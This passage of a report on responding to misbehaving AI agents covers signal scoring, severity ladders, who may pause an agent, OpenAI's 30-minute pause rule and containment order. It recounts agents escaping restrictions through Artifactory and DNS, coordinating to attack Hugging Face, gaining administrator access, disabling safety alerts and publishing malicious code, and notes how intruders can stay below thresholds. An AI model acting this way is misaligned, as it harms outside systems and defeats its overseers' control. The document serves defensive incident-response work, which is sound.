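If an agent reads data outside its task, the odds that it is harmful rise to 20 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. Almost every agent that sets off this alert is harmless, even though the signal is 20 times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones. If the agent then reads credentials for several systems, the probability rises to about 9%. If it also signs in to a new host, the probability rises to 75%.

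Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the signals are independent within each group. For example, a harmless run that shows one signal must be no more likely than other harmless runs to show another. Credential reads and new sign-ins often aren't independent, because a job that installs software on a new server does both. If they were, they would occur together in 0.02% of harmless runs (1% × 2%). Suppose they actually occur together in 0.15% of harmless runs and, as before, in 30% of harmful ones. Their joint ratio is then 30 divided by 0.15, or 200, rather than 1,500, and the probability after all three signals is 29% instead of 75%.

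This kind of overlap can make a team far too confident, and the easiest mistake is to count one action several times. If an agent logs in with a stolen key, the identity system, the server and the network monitor may each raise an alert about that login, but together the three alerts should get little more weight than a single alert.

Innocent explanations can also enter the calculation, as ratios below one. A maintenance record that names the same machine and the same hour is much more common in harmless cases, so it should lower the odds sharply. Evidence that an authorised test launched the agent should lower the odds very little, because this is also true of an agent that exceeds its limits during a test.

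The prior deserves as much care as the ratios. If 1 run in 100 were harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, which might be realistic for hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, reading data outside the task would alone put the probability that a run is harmful at 17%. But the ratios would change too, since agents in such tests scan networks and try passwords as part of the job. A team therefore needs a different prior and set of ratios for each kind of work.

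### When a stop is worth its cost

A probability doesn't settle whether to act. That also depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the run is harmful, C the cost of stopping a harmless run, and L the harm that stopping a harmful one prevents, after subtracting the cost of the stop itself. A team that stops the agent expects to lose (1 − p) × C through wrongful stops. If it lets the agent continue, it expects to lose p × L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when:

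p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a justified stop prevents $500,000 of harm. A short pause that costs $5,000 if wrong is worthwhile above a probability of about 1%, while a full shutdown that costs $300,000 if wrong is worthwhile only above 37.5%. The team should do neither after the out-of-task read alone (0.2%), but should pause the agent after the credential read (9%). After the new sign-in, it should shut the system down if the signals are independent (75%) but only keep the agent paused if they overlap (29%), so estimating the overlap matters for the shutdown decision but not for the pause.

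If the team takes the base-10 logarithm of each ratio beforehand, responders can add points during an incident instead of multiplying ratios. In the example, reading data outside the task scores 1.3 points, credential reads score 1.7, and a new sign-in scores 1.5. If credential reads and a new sign-in overlap, they score 2.3 together. The pause threshold is 2 points, and the shutdown threshold is about 3.8.

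Use of a decoy credential could reach the pause threshold on its own. Suppose nobody used the decoy in 3,000 ordinary runs. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If half of the harmful runs in staged attacks used it, the ratio of the harmful rate to the ordinary rate would probably be at least 500, or 2.7 points.

The thresholds above compare each action with doing nothing, but a team considering a shutdown has often already paused the agent. If the pause has prevented $400,000 of the $500,000 in harm, the shutdown can prevent only the remaining $100,000, and its threshold rises to 75%. The harm also depends on what the agent can reach, not only on what it has done. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) recommends including potential access in severity criteria for this reason. If the agent could do $5 million of damage, the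 shutdown threshold falls to about 6%, so an out-of-task read and a credential read would be enough to justify it.

The formula stops being useful when the possible loss is very large. With $50 million at risk, a $5,000 pause is worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is the prior in this example, so the team could justify pausing every agent before seeing any signal. Either the loss estimate is too high or an agent has more access than it should, and an escalation rule can't fix excessive access.

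### A severity ladder

The thresholds can now define a series of escalation levels. These levels are based on the invented figures, so an organisation would have to replace the points with its own.

| Level | Trigger | Points | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Review | One signal other than use of a decoy | Under 2 | Let the agent run and compare its actions with its task |
| 2. Pause | Two different signals, or use of a decoy | 2 to 3.8 | Suspend the agent and keep its records |
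| 3. Shutdown | Three signals with separate causes, or use of a decoy and one unrelated signal | Over 3.8 | Stop the agent, its copies and the service they run on |
| 4. Emergency | Confirmed administrator access, or entry into another organisation's systems | Any | Shut down and bring in senior management |

The emergency level doesn't use points because the harm has already begun and the probability no longer matters much. At the other levels, responders only have to recognise the signals and check that they have separate causes.

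The coding agent that opened a password store at two in the morning and then logged in to a second server would score 2.3 points, enough for a pause. The probability that it was harmful would be only about 2%, so roughly 49 of every 50 such pauses would interrupt a harmless agent. The pauses would still be worthwhile, because those 49 cost $245,000 in total and the remaining one prevents $500,000 of harm. Managers need to understand this before they adopt the rule, because if they treat every pause of a harmless agent as an error, responders will soon stop pausing agents.

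OpenAI's own plan, published in August 2026, relies on particular behaviours rather than a total. OpenAI was still developing its framework at the time, and lists these examples of triggers:

- attempts to get around a boundary
- unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs
- getting around another organisation's security controls

The framework will also assign a response to each level of severity, but OpenAI hasn't published those levels. OpenAI's later document, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 16), covers what the company will disclose but not when responders should stop an agent.

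The best feature of this list is that it includes attempts, so the failed requests of July 6 would have qualified. The message board that responders found on June 27 would have qualified too. The list is weaker on credentials and data. An agent that reads dozens of keys it has permission to read, or copies files unrelated to its task, has not clearly crossed a boundary. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors look for data theft, so the finished framework may well cover these cases. A rule based on single behaviours is easier to follow than a points system, but several lesser signals may never trigger escalation if none of them qualifies alone.

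Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* has no rule for combining signals, so several weak signals together could get the same response as one. Its most severe level, P0, is for agents that have caused harm or are causing it, for example through unauthorised payments or a leak of personal data. P1 covers a detected bypass of policy, such as a successful prompt injection. P2 covers unusual behaviour without confirmed harm, including unexpected tool calls and gaps in the audit log. For P2 and P3 incidents, the listed response is to open a tracking issue, update the policy and schedule a fix for the next development cycle.

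Under this scheme, a responder could reasonably classify the out-of-task read, the credential read and the new sign-in as three P2 incidents and leave the agent running. Another might treat the combination as a policy bypass and choose P1, but the workflow doesn't specify how many anomalies justify escalating. It also gives conflicting instructions for P1, which a responder should not have to resolve during an intrusion. The flowchart requires the kill switch (a command that stops the agent at once) at both P0 and P1, while the detailed P1 instructions require only disabling a tool or policy rule, switching the agent to read-only mode and reviewing the logs.

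Severity and certainty should also be calculated differently. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a matrix from OWASP's guide that rates an incident from 1 to 4 on five kinds of impact, including data confidentiality, availability and reputation, and uses the highest rating as the overall severity. Taking the maximum makes sense for harm, because a catastrophic data leak is no less serious if the service stays online. It would work poorly for evidence, because three moderate signals together can be far more convincing than the strongest one alone. A ladder needs both the impact ratings, which help to estimate L, and the combined signals, which give p.

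### Why responders can leave intent until later

None of these calculations depends on whether the agent is malicious. A company loses the same secrets whether an outsider's agent takes them, a hijacked agent sends them out, or its own agent copies them while trying to finish a task. The logs often don't show which of these happened, as The Hacker News also notes.

Reading an agent's reasoning is of limited help in establishing its intent. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent reasoned that it should not harm real outside systems, and paused. OpenAI reports that another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and that the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents read the same board, judged the activity unethical and refused to join in. A responder trying to establish intent would have reached different conclusions depending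 on which agent they looked at and when, even though all of these agents had access to the same stolen credentials.

An agent can cause harm without having a harmful goal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reviewed the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and concluded that the agents seemed focused on completing their tasks rather than pursuing any broader aim. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model first reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack, then decided that its environment was staged and published it. The package ran on fifteen real systems. A rule that required evidence of malice would probably have let that model continue.

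The Institute for Security and Technology also offers a warning scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Like the ladder above, it rises partly as indicators converge, and three or more in a single case are among the criteria for Level 4. The scale is useful to policymakers because it mainly tracks how common the behaviours it lists have become across the industry, and the institute placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. But a responder with one suspicious agent needs indicators that appear directly in the logs, and the scale's seven indicators include scheming and deception, which depend on what the model is trying to do.

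Intent does affect how much harm to expect. A criminal might sell stolen data or hold it for ransom, whereas an agent cheating on a test probably would not. The team can account for this in the formula without identifying the culprit. If a criminal's agent would do $900,000 of damage, the company's own agent would do $100,000, and the two are equally likely, the team can use the average of $500,000. It can revise the figure later, when intent matters for cleanup and for deciding whether to restart the agent.

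OpenAI makes a similar separation in a monitoring service for developers who use its models. *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag means someone needs to review the agent's actions. It doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed instructions. The service can still stop some conversations before anyone does that review. Because it checks actions while the agent keeps working, a harmful action may already be complete when the flag arrives, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it.

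### How accurate the monitors are

Teams have to measure the ratios they use in a real rule. They usually have plenty of ordinary runs to show how often each signal appears in harmless runs. Harmful runs are rare, so teams have to stage attacks or rely on a few past incidents, which may not resemble the next one.

*SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can detect misconduct by other models. Agents were given an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without being noticed. Other models then read the transcripts and rated how suspicious each one was. The best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen transcript with sabotage as more suspicious than one without 87% of the time.

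A monitor's detection rate depends on how suspicious a transcript must be to trigger an alert, which the team has to choose, so the AUC alone doesn't determine it. The AUC can be roughly converted to a detection rate if the suspicion scores for harmful and harmless transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a monitor with an AUC of 0.87 that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would catch about 23% of harmful ones, for a ratio of 23. At a 5% false alarm rate, it would catch about 48%, but the ratio would fall to about 10. The real curves may differ, and newer monitors may well do better, although newer agents may also be better at hiding. On these figures, even a good monitor of 2025 would have been one more weak signal to combine with others.

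OpenAI's evidence about its own monitors is more encouraging but less complete. Besides the chain-of-thought monitors, it tested "auto-review", in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. However, OpenAI's technical report gives no false-positive rate for either system. Without one, outsiders can't calculate how much an alert should raise suspicion, because a monitor that flagged every action would have passed the same test.

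### Too many alerts, or signals too far apart

Even a good signal can produce more alerts than a team can handle if the company runs enough agents. Suppose the company in the example has 10,000 runs a day, and on average one of them is harmful. The table shows what each rule would produce, allowing for the overlap between credential reads and new sign-ins.

| Rule for raising an alert | False alerts per day | Harmful runs caught |
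|---|---|---|
| Data outside the task | 300 | 60% |
| Data outside the task and credential reads | 3 | 30% |
| Both of these and a new sign-in | Fewer than 1 | 18% |

Requiring more signals makes each alert far more believable but misses more of the harmful runs. The ratios show what an alert means once it has appeared, but not how many intruders never trigger one. A rule that accepts any two of the six signals would catch more harmful runs than one that requires a particular pair, but it would also raise more false alerts. The team should choose the balance by weighing the disruption from extra pauses against the harm they prevent, not by how many alerts its current staff can read.

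Teams can also reduce the noise without raising the threshold. Elastic, which sells security software, advises against trusting everything a known agent does. It recommends alerts on outcomes such as access to credential files, connections to unusual destinations and programs set to restart automatically. Alerts on how an agent works, such as opening a command shell, can then depend on which program started the shell. Elastic profits from such alerts, but its advice makes sense because these outcomes should be rarer in harmless runs than shells and scripts are, and so should have higher ratios.

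Agent-driven attacks also raise the volume of alerts, so overload is most likely during an intrusion, when a missed alert does the most harm. Grouping related alerts into one case helps, because if each alert goes to a different analyst, nobody may see enough of them to reach the threshold. Elastic found that two separate investigations, one prompted by a suspicious web domain and the other by several related alerts, led back to a single sequence of events on a developer's Mac where Claude Code was in use. The machine had already produced many noisy alerts about tunnels and AI tools.

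The opposite difficulty is activity spread over so long a period that the signals never appear together. OpenAI's chronology shows how far apart they can be:

| Date (2026) | First known instance |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes an arbitrary file to Artifactory |
| May 12 | An agent posts a message for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet |
| June 12 | Agents use it to reach an internal service |
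| June 17 | Two agents hold a two-way exchange on another Artifactory server |
| June 26 | Agents obtain administrator access |

These are only the first known instances, and the agents were probably active in between, but a rule that checked for different signals within 24 hours could easily have missed the pattern across those 67 days. Separate totals for each agent would not have helped much either, because different agents contributed at different times and a new run would have started again from zero. Defenders should also keep totals for whatever the agents share, such as a credential or a service like Artifactory. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend using common identifiers to link actions across agents and tools, since some attack patterns don't show up when the logs are read one event at a time.

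A longer window also collects more harmless signals. If an agent's account has a 3% chance of an innocent out-of-task read each day, it has a 60% chance of at least one in 30 days. Even if every harmful account showed the signal in that time, the signal's likelihood ratio could not exceed about 1.7, compared with 20 for a single run. Over long periods, common signals therefore become nearly worthless, and only rare ones, such as use of a decoy, keep most of their value.

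A patient intruder can still stay below every threshold by using one valid credential at a time and reading only what that credential allows. Lowering the thresholds enough to catch this would pause many harmless agents. Capping how many secrets each credential can read per month would limit the damage even if nobody recognised the intrusion.

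## Who may act without asking, and what happens when nobody decides

With a severity ladder, responders know which signals justify pausing an agent, but they may still need permission to act. A company can give that permission in advance. Otherwise, the delay depends largely on how many people have to agree and whether responders can contact them all at once.

### How long approval takes

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose a company requires three managers to approve a pause, one after another, and each takes 20 minutes on average to answer. Suppose also that their answer times follow an exponential distribution, a common model of waiting in which most answers come fairly soon and a few take very long. The chance that a single manager takes more than 30 minutes is e^(−30/20), or 22%. The chance that three in a row take more than 30 minutes is:

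e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2) = 0.223 × 3.625 = 81%

The three terms in brackets cover the cases in which none, one or two of the managers have answered after 30 minutes. If the company instead pages two people at once and lets either decide, the decision takes more than 30 minutes only if neither answers in that time. The chance of that is 0.223 × 0.223, or 5%.

| Who must answer | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 30 minutes | Agent's actions during the average wait |
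|---|---|---|---|
| Three managers in turn | 60 minutes | 81% | 163 |
| One manager | 20 minutes | 22% | 54 |
| Either of two people paged together | 10 minutes | 5% | 27 |

The last column uses the average pace of the July intrusion, when OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions in just under 108 hours, or 163 an hour. At that pace, agents could take about 80 actions during a 30-minute wait. At the pace of July 11, the busiest day, they could take about 160. Many of the agents' actions in July achieved nothing, so these counts don't measure damage.

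The 5% is probably too low, because it is calculated as if each person's failure to answer were independent of the other's. Both may be on the same flight, or the paging system may be down. If such events make both people unreachable 10% of the time, the chance of waiting more than half an hour rises to about 14%. Adding names to the list does little to help when the paging system is down, so the company also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers.

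### A sample grant

A written grant of authority can be short. This one is for the company in the earlier example, whose coding agent opened a password store at two in the morning.

> The on-call responder in security and the on-call engineer for the agent platform may each pause a coding agent without asking when an alert reaches level 2 on the severity ladder, or when a running agent stops sending records to the monitoring system. They may suspend the agent and any other run that shares its credential or task, revoke those credentials, end open sessions and block outside connections, but they may not delete data or shut down a shared service. This authority covers every coding agent on the development and test networks, including copies that start after the alert. The exception is the agent that installs security updates on customers' servers, whose owner agrees that responders may block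 new installations but may not interrupt one in progress. If nobody has recorded evidence that the alert is false within 30 minutes of the page, the on-call responder must pause the agent, even if someone has acknowledged the page. If nobody answers within 10 minutes, the platform suspends the agent. Whoever acts must tell the agent's owner at once and record the signals, the actions and their times within an hour. A reviewer from outside both teams examines each use by the end of the next working day. The company will not penalise anyone who follows these rules in good faith and stops a harmless agent. This authority expires on March 31, 2027, unless the heads of both teams renew it.

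The grant identifies its holders by on-call role because a named manager may be on holiday, while the duty schedule always shows who is on call. Either holder can act alone, so the company doesn't have to wait for both to agree.

The trigger consists of things a responder can see, including a loss of monitoring, because an agent may interfere with the system that raises alerts. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts meant to flag misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. A rule that takes effect only after an alert would not have worked against those agents, but missing records are also a signal, as long as the agent can't switch off the system that checks for them.

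The list of actions has to be specific enough for a responder to act on it at night without asking anyone. In the earlier example, an open session kept working after responders withdrew the token. If the grant covered only "revoking access", the responder would not know whether ending the session needed separate approval.

Prior authority also has to cover more than the agent that triggered the alert. Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident*, an independent investigation by an AI safety organisation, found that the experiments OpenAI started on July 8 launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 attacked Hugging Face. At one minute per agent, a responder would have needed nearly 12 hours to stop those 700. OpenAI had to widen its response several times. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs on July 19, and OpenAI blocked the whole evaluation on July 20. According to OpenAI,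 staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work using the main model and its close relatives, but they found and shut down one more version on July 29. Prior authority over every run of a given model or task would at least have let responders take each of those steps without asking again.

Owners should agree to exceptions before an incident and name each one individually. If the grant just excludes "critical systems", responders and owners will argue during the incident about what counts as critical. Each exception should also state what responders can do instead. For example, the agent that installs updates is a reasonable exception because stopping it halfway could leave customers' servers broken, but responders can still prevent it from starting updates on more servers.

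An expiry date forces the teams to check that the grant still matches their systems. But if the grant lapses unnoticed on a Friday, the weekend's responders will have no authority to act without asking. The company should set the date on a working day and remind both heads well before it. The grant's expiry should not affect a pause already in force.

Because responders must keep a record, investigators can separate interpretation from authorisation without reconstructing both from chat messages. A responder needs to note only when the alert arrived, when they decided it met the rule, when they acted and when the activity stopped. They should write the full account only after acting, because writing it earlier would delay the response.

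The reviewer should judge the responder's decision by whether the signals met the trigger and the action was on the list, not by whether the agent turned out to be harmless. Most worthwhile pauses may interrupt a harmless agent, as the severity ladder's example showed, so a responder who follows the rule perfectly will usually seem wrong. Colleagues notice the work they lose to a needless pause but may never learn about an intrusion that a pause prevented. Without written protection for responders who follow the rule, a sensible employee would learn to wait. The protection doesn't have to cover someone who deletes data or ignores an exception.

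### When another team owns the agent

Security staff typically control accounts and networks, but often have no power over the experiment or product they are worried about. Research teams control their experiments, and business teams are responsible for their products. If security stops a training run, the researchers lose computing time and may miss a deadline. If it suspends a customer-service agent, the business team has to deal with the customers. Both teams therefore have good reason to want a veto, and security may not even have access to the command that stops the agent.

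How a company classifies an incident can also leave its security team without authority to act. Misalignment means a model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. If a company treats misalignment as a research question, the decision about containment can be delayed until a meeting, and researchers may want to let the behaviour continue to study it. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and may require several specialist teams.

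If a security team suspects an employee of stealing data, it can usually suspend that person's account without first asking the manager whose project will suffer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends treating every AI agent as a privileged insider with bounded access. A company that accepts this comparison has little reason to give an agent's owner a veto that an employee's manager doesn't have.

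The owner's objections become stronger as the stop gets longer, so it makes sense to divide decisions by how much they cost and how easily someone can reverse them. One workable division is:

| Decision | Who decides | Role of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an agent or experiment for up to four hours | Any on-call person in security, safety or research | They tell the owner immediately |
| Revoke credentials or cut network access | Security | The owner lists dangerous side effects beforehand |
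| Dismiss a severe alert as false | Two people from different teams | Either can refuse |
| Extend a pause or end an experiment | Safety lead, after hearing the research owner | Security advises on what the agent can still reach |
| Shut down a service that customers use | Business owner, or the security lead if the owner doesn't answer within 15 minutes | Safety and research supply evidence |
| Restore access | Security and safety together | The owner asks but doesn't decide alone |

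Under this division, one person can pause an agent, but two people are needed to declare a severe alert false, because a mistaken dismissal gives an intruder more time, whereas a mistaken pause loses a few hours of work. The owner still has strong influence over any measure that lasts beyond the night.

Even when an agent belongs to an outsider, the machines it has broken into have owners inside the company. At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on machines that process datasets for users, so isolating those machines would have interrupted a live product. The security team needed authority over parts of that product, regardless of who controlled the agents. If an agent has been hijacked, its owner may also want it kept running, and the page that hijacked it may belong to someone else.

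OpenAI has promised to clarify who decides whether to pause or end activity, isolate systems, impose containment measures, notify outsiders and approve restoration. The technical report doesn't assign these decisions to particular people or teams.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) introduced a default-to-pause rule for the company's own training and testing. The August 26 technical report added rules on what the people on call may do and a plan for when nobody answers a page.

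| Situation | What should happen | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring surfaces concerning activity | Staff receive a notification within 30 minutes | A goal |
| The alert is among the most severe, such as one for breaching a critical security boundary | The system pages responders at any hour | In use |
| Responders have received the page | They can end the relevant experiments | An option |
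| The safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false | They pause the activity | An expectation |
| Nobody responds within "a short period of time" | Software terminates the evaluation | In development |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures "call for" teams to pause immediately once the half-hour is up. OpenAI's own wording, that teams "are expected to" pause, is slightly weaker. An annoyed researcher has more room to argue with a responder for a ten-minute delay if the pause is expected rather than required.

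The word "conclusively" matters most in OpenAI's rule, because it means that doubt leads to a pause. Someone has to show that the alert is false to keep the agent running, whereas an ordinary rule requires someone to show that the agent is dangerous before stopping it. The on-call staff on June 27 had an explanation for the alert, but they could not have shown that the alert was false, because they had confirmed that agents were using Artifactory to reach other systems.

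OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training through rewards). After August 7, it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, a stronger model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, although the figure varies widely by type of work.

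If a notification takes the full 30 minutes and the responders then take their full 30 minutes, the agent keeps working for an hour after the monitoring surfaces its activity. That is enough time for about 160 actions at July's average pace. Any time the agent worked unnoticed before that adds to the hour.

Even so, the rule would have greatly sped up the response on July 19, when nearly six hours passed between an alert and the first stops. A pause at 12:33 UTC, 30 minutes after that alert, would have come more than three hours before the agents gained full control of an underlying machine. But OpenAI attached its deadline to alerts from chain-of-thought monitoring, and the alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from a cybersecurity tool. Read strictly, the deadline might not have applied to either. OpenAI is writing a broader protocol for anything that automated monitoring or an employee detects,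 and it would make sense to use the same deadline there.

The rule also leaves unclear who decides when the three teams disagree. If security thinks the flag is real and research is sure it isn't, the word "conclusively" suggests they should pause, but someone still has to give the order.

### September 20: an alert that someone answered

An incident on Sunday, September 20, tested these rules about a month after OpenAI announced them. An agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues, with access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it looked for a way out and found that it could send questions to an outside chatbot through the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*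 reports that the agent first asked for the capital of France as a test, then sent 18 more questions, including four about ways to reach more of the internet.

Most of these times come from CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*, which doesn't state a time zone. The 10:32 deadline is inferred from OpenAI's August rule.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50:23 a.m. | The agent receives its first answer from outside |
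| 10:02:11 a.m. | Monitoring raises an alert at the highest priority |
| Before 10:05:11 a.m. | A human reviewer acknowledges it |
| 10:32:11 a.m. | Half an hour has passed since the alert |
| 12:34:30 p.m. | Someone stops the run by hand |

Detection took about 12 minutes and acknowledgement less than three, both well within OpenAI's goals. The run then continued for about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute limit began with the alert, the run stopped two hours late. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said the run hadn't stopped automatically as expected, and that this caused confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it.

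People who expect software to stop a dangerous run may assume that a run is acceptable if the software doesn't stop it. The written rule should require responders to act as if no automatic stop existed, and to check afterwards why the software didn't stop the run.

In August OpenAI was building a way to terminate evaluations if nobody responded to a page. If that safeguard worked only when nobody responded, it would have done nothing on September 20, because a reviewer responded quickly. OpenAI may have built something different by then, so we can't conclude that this caused the failure. But any system that stops its timer when a reviewer acknowledges a page carries the same risk, because the reviewer may not have decided anything yet. The timer should keep running until they record a decision.

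This incident is better evidence of procedural delay than anything from June or July. The monitoring worked and a person saw the alert within minutes, but stopping the activity clearly took longer, mainly because nobody was sure what should happen next. Some of the delay may have come from carrying out the order to stop, since OpenAI hasn't published when somebody gave it. The harm was small, and there is no sign that serious damage occurred during the delay. The agent never identified the blogger, though the published times don't show how many of its questions it sent after the alert.

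Detection had failed in other cases, though. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI later found more agents that had reached outside services through DNS. The monitoring had rated some of those cases less severe than it should have. A case that never gets the highest severity doesn't trigger a page at any hour, so the 30-minute pause may never happen.

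The UK AI Security Institute acted faster that summer. On Tuesday, July 28, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during its tests of an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection. This shows that a research organisation can stop its own tests of a powerful model within about an hour, but not that the institute's rules were better, because it may have had more staff at work on a Tuesday than OpenAI had on a Sunday.

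After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and tested its systems further. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model involved will not resume training and that OpenAI plans a fresh run. OpenAI also added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the access. Mediafax reports that the delay led OpenAI to review its procedures for intervening. The most useful changes would be to name one person who must give the order to intervene and to make the deadline binding on them.

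### Choosing the deadline

A deadline gives responders a third choice besides pausing an agent at once and leaving it alone. They can investigate while it runs and pause it only if they haven't cleared the alert in time. Let p again be the probability that the agent is harmful and C the cost of pausing a harmless one. Let H be the damage a harmful agent would do before the deadline, and q the share of false alerts that responders can clear by then. Pausing at once is the cheaper choice when:

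p × H > (1 − p) × q × C, which rearranges to p > qC / (qC + H)

Suppose a needless pause costs $5,000 and responders can clear 80% of false alerts within 30 minutes. Waiting 30 minutes before pausing then saves an average of $4,000 per false alert (qC). If a harmful agent would do $500,000 of damage spread evenly over ten hours, waiting would allow $25,000 of that damage (H), so pausing at once is worthwhile if the probability that the agent is harmful is above about 14%. If the agent would do the same damage evenly over one hour, H rises to $250,000 and the threshold falls to about 1.6%.

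These figures are also invented, but they show why a deadline that suited human intruders may be too long for agents. The password-store read and the new login gave a probability of about 2%. Responders could reasonably investigate for half an hour first if the intruder were slow, but when it can finish within the hour, they should pause first and investigate afterwards, as the severity ladder requires at level 2. OpenAI's rules allow for this because responders can end an experiment without waiting for the deadline.

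The formula assumes that responders never clear a harmful agent by mistake. If they sometimes do, waiting becomes riskier and the thresholds should be lower.

### Rushed decisions, needless pauses and wrongly cleared alerts

Thirty minutes is too little time to understand an intrusion. OpenAI needed until July 20, the day after the alert, to link its agents to Hugging Face, and far longer to reconstruct what they had done. But a default-to-pause rule only requires the security team to decide by the deadline whether it can prove the alert false. If it can't, the pause gives it more time to investigate. Some teams will object that a deadline forces bad decisions, and their case is much stronger where a pause is itself dangerous, for example when an agent is halfway through moving a database. For those systems the owner has to define a safer default, such as finishing the current step and starting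 no more.

A second worry is the cost of interrupting so much harmless work, which depends heavily on how quickly someone can examine an alert. Suppose a company has ten false alerts a week at this level, and anyone who answers can clear a false one immediately. With three managers paged in turn, the 30-minute deadline would expire on about eight of the ten, and at $5,000 each, the needless pauses would cost about $40,000 a week. With two people paged together, it would expire on one alert every two weeks, for about $2,500 a week. Most of the cost of the default therefore comes from slow approval, which the company can fix. OpenAI's experience also suggests that pausing late can be expensive. In the summer, it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, and it says its new security measures have brought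 great cost and delay to its research.

An intruder who knows the rule could also set off alerts to keep a company's agents paused, perhaps by planting text on pages the agents read. This risk is a good reason to pause only the affected agents and their copies. Ignoring the alerts would be worse, because an outsider who can trigger them this way may also be able to give the agents harmful instructions.

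The most worrying objection for companies is that a deadline pressures responders to call alerts false. If a pause is automatic unless someone clears the alert, a tired reviewer with an impatient research team on the phone can easily avoid the pause by clearing it. Reviewers can also make mistakes without any pressure. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found problems in how it had interpreted some alerts. In some cases, OpenAI had taken an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that its attempt to reach the outside had failed, even though its requests had gone through.

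A strict definition of "false" would prevent some of these errors. An alert should count as false only if the activity didn't happen or someone had specifically authorised it. By that definition, an alert about a failed attempt to get past a boundary is real, and responders can't dismiss an alert as false just because they can explain its source.

Requiring two people from different teams to clear a severe alert should also help, but it slows the clearance. With two people on call and the same 20-minute average, both would answer within half an hour only 60% of the time, so 40% of false alerts would end in a pause. If the company pages four people and accepts any two, that figure drops to about 4%, but waking four people for each severe alert is reasonable only if such alerts are rare.

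Two reviewers can still make the same mistake, especially if the second trusts the first, so the company should have someone with no stake in the experiment re-examine a random sample of cleared alerts each month. If that person finds that responders wrongly cleared 5 out of 100, managers can use that rough error rate when they next set the deadline.

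## Containment actions, their order and their side effects

Every containment action leaves the intruder some way to continue. If responders pause the agent, the keys it stole still work, and if they revoke the keys, the agent can look for others. Responders therefore usually need several actions, and taking them in the wrong order can destroy evidence or give the intruder time to adapt.

### What each action does

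An AI agent works in a loop in which the model proposes a command and a surrounding program runs it and returns the result. Pausing the agent stops this loop, usually within seconds, and responders can later resume it from the same point. A pause does little damage unless the agent was halfway through changing a database or a live system. But programs that the agent has already started keep running. OpenAI reports that its agents installed a script on Hugging Face's workers that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset. If someone had paused the agent that installed the script, another agent could have kept sending it commands. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that US lawmakers are pushing for AI kill switches, but a switch that only ends the agent would also leave such programs running.

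Cutting egress keeps data from leaving and prevents outsiders from controlling programs inside. A tested firewall rule takes effect within minutes, and responders can reverse it as quickly. When they apply it, they also have to drop connections that are already open. The rule doesn't protect internal systems, and it fails if the agent can send its traffic through a service that still has outside access, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory in July and with DNS in September. At Hugging Face, a rule that let workers keep reaching the company's own website could have failed to stop the script, because the script's commands were stored there. A strict rule will break jobs that download software, and it will also break remote logging unless it exempts the route to the log store.

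Withdrawing a tool, such as a browser or a database connection, is a smaller step. A customer-service agent that can no longer issue refunds can still answer questions, and responders can restore the tool in a minute. However, a persistent agent may look for a substitute. OpenAI found that during training, its models probed their surroundings especially often when the tools they expected were missing or broken. In one run, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site had no option for this. The agent searched until it found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that to change the time. If an agent has already crossed a boundary, it is therefore safer to pause it before taking its tools away.

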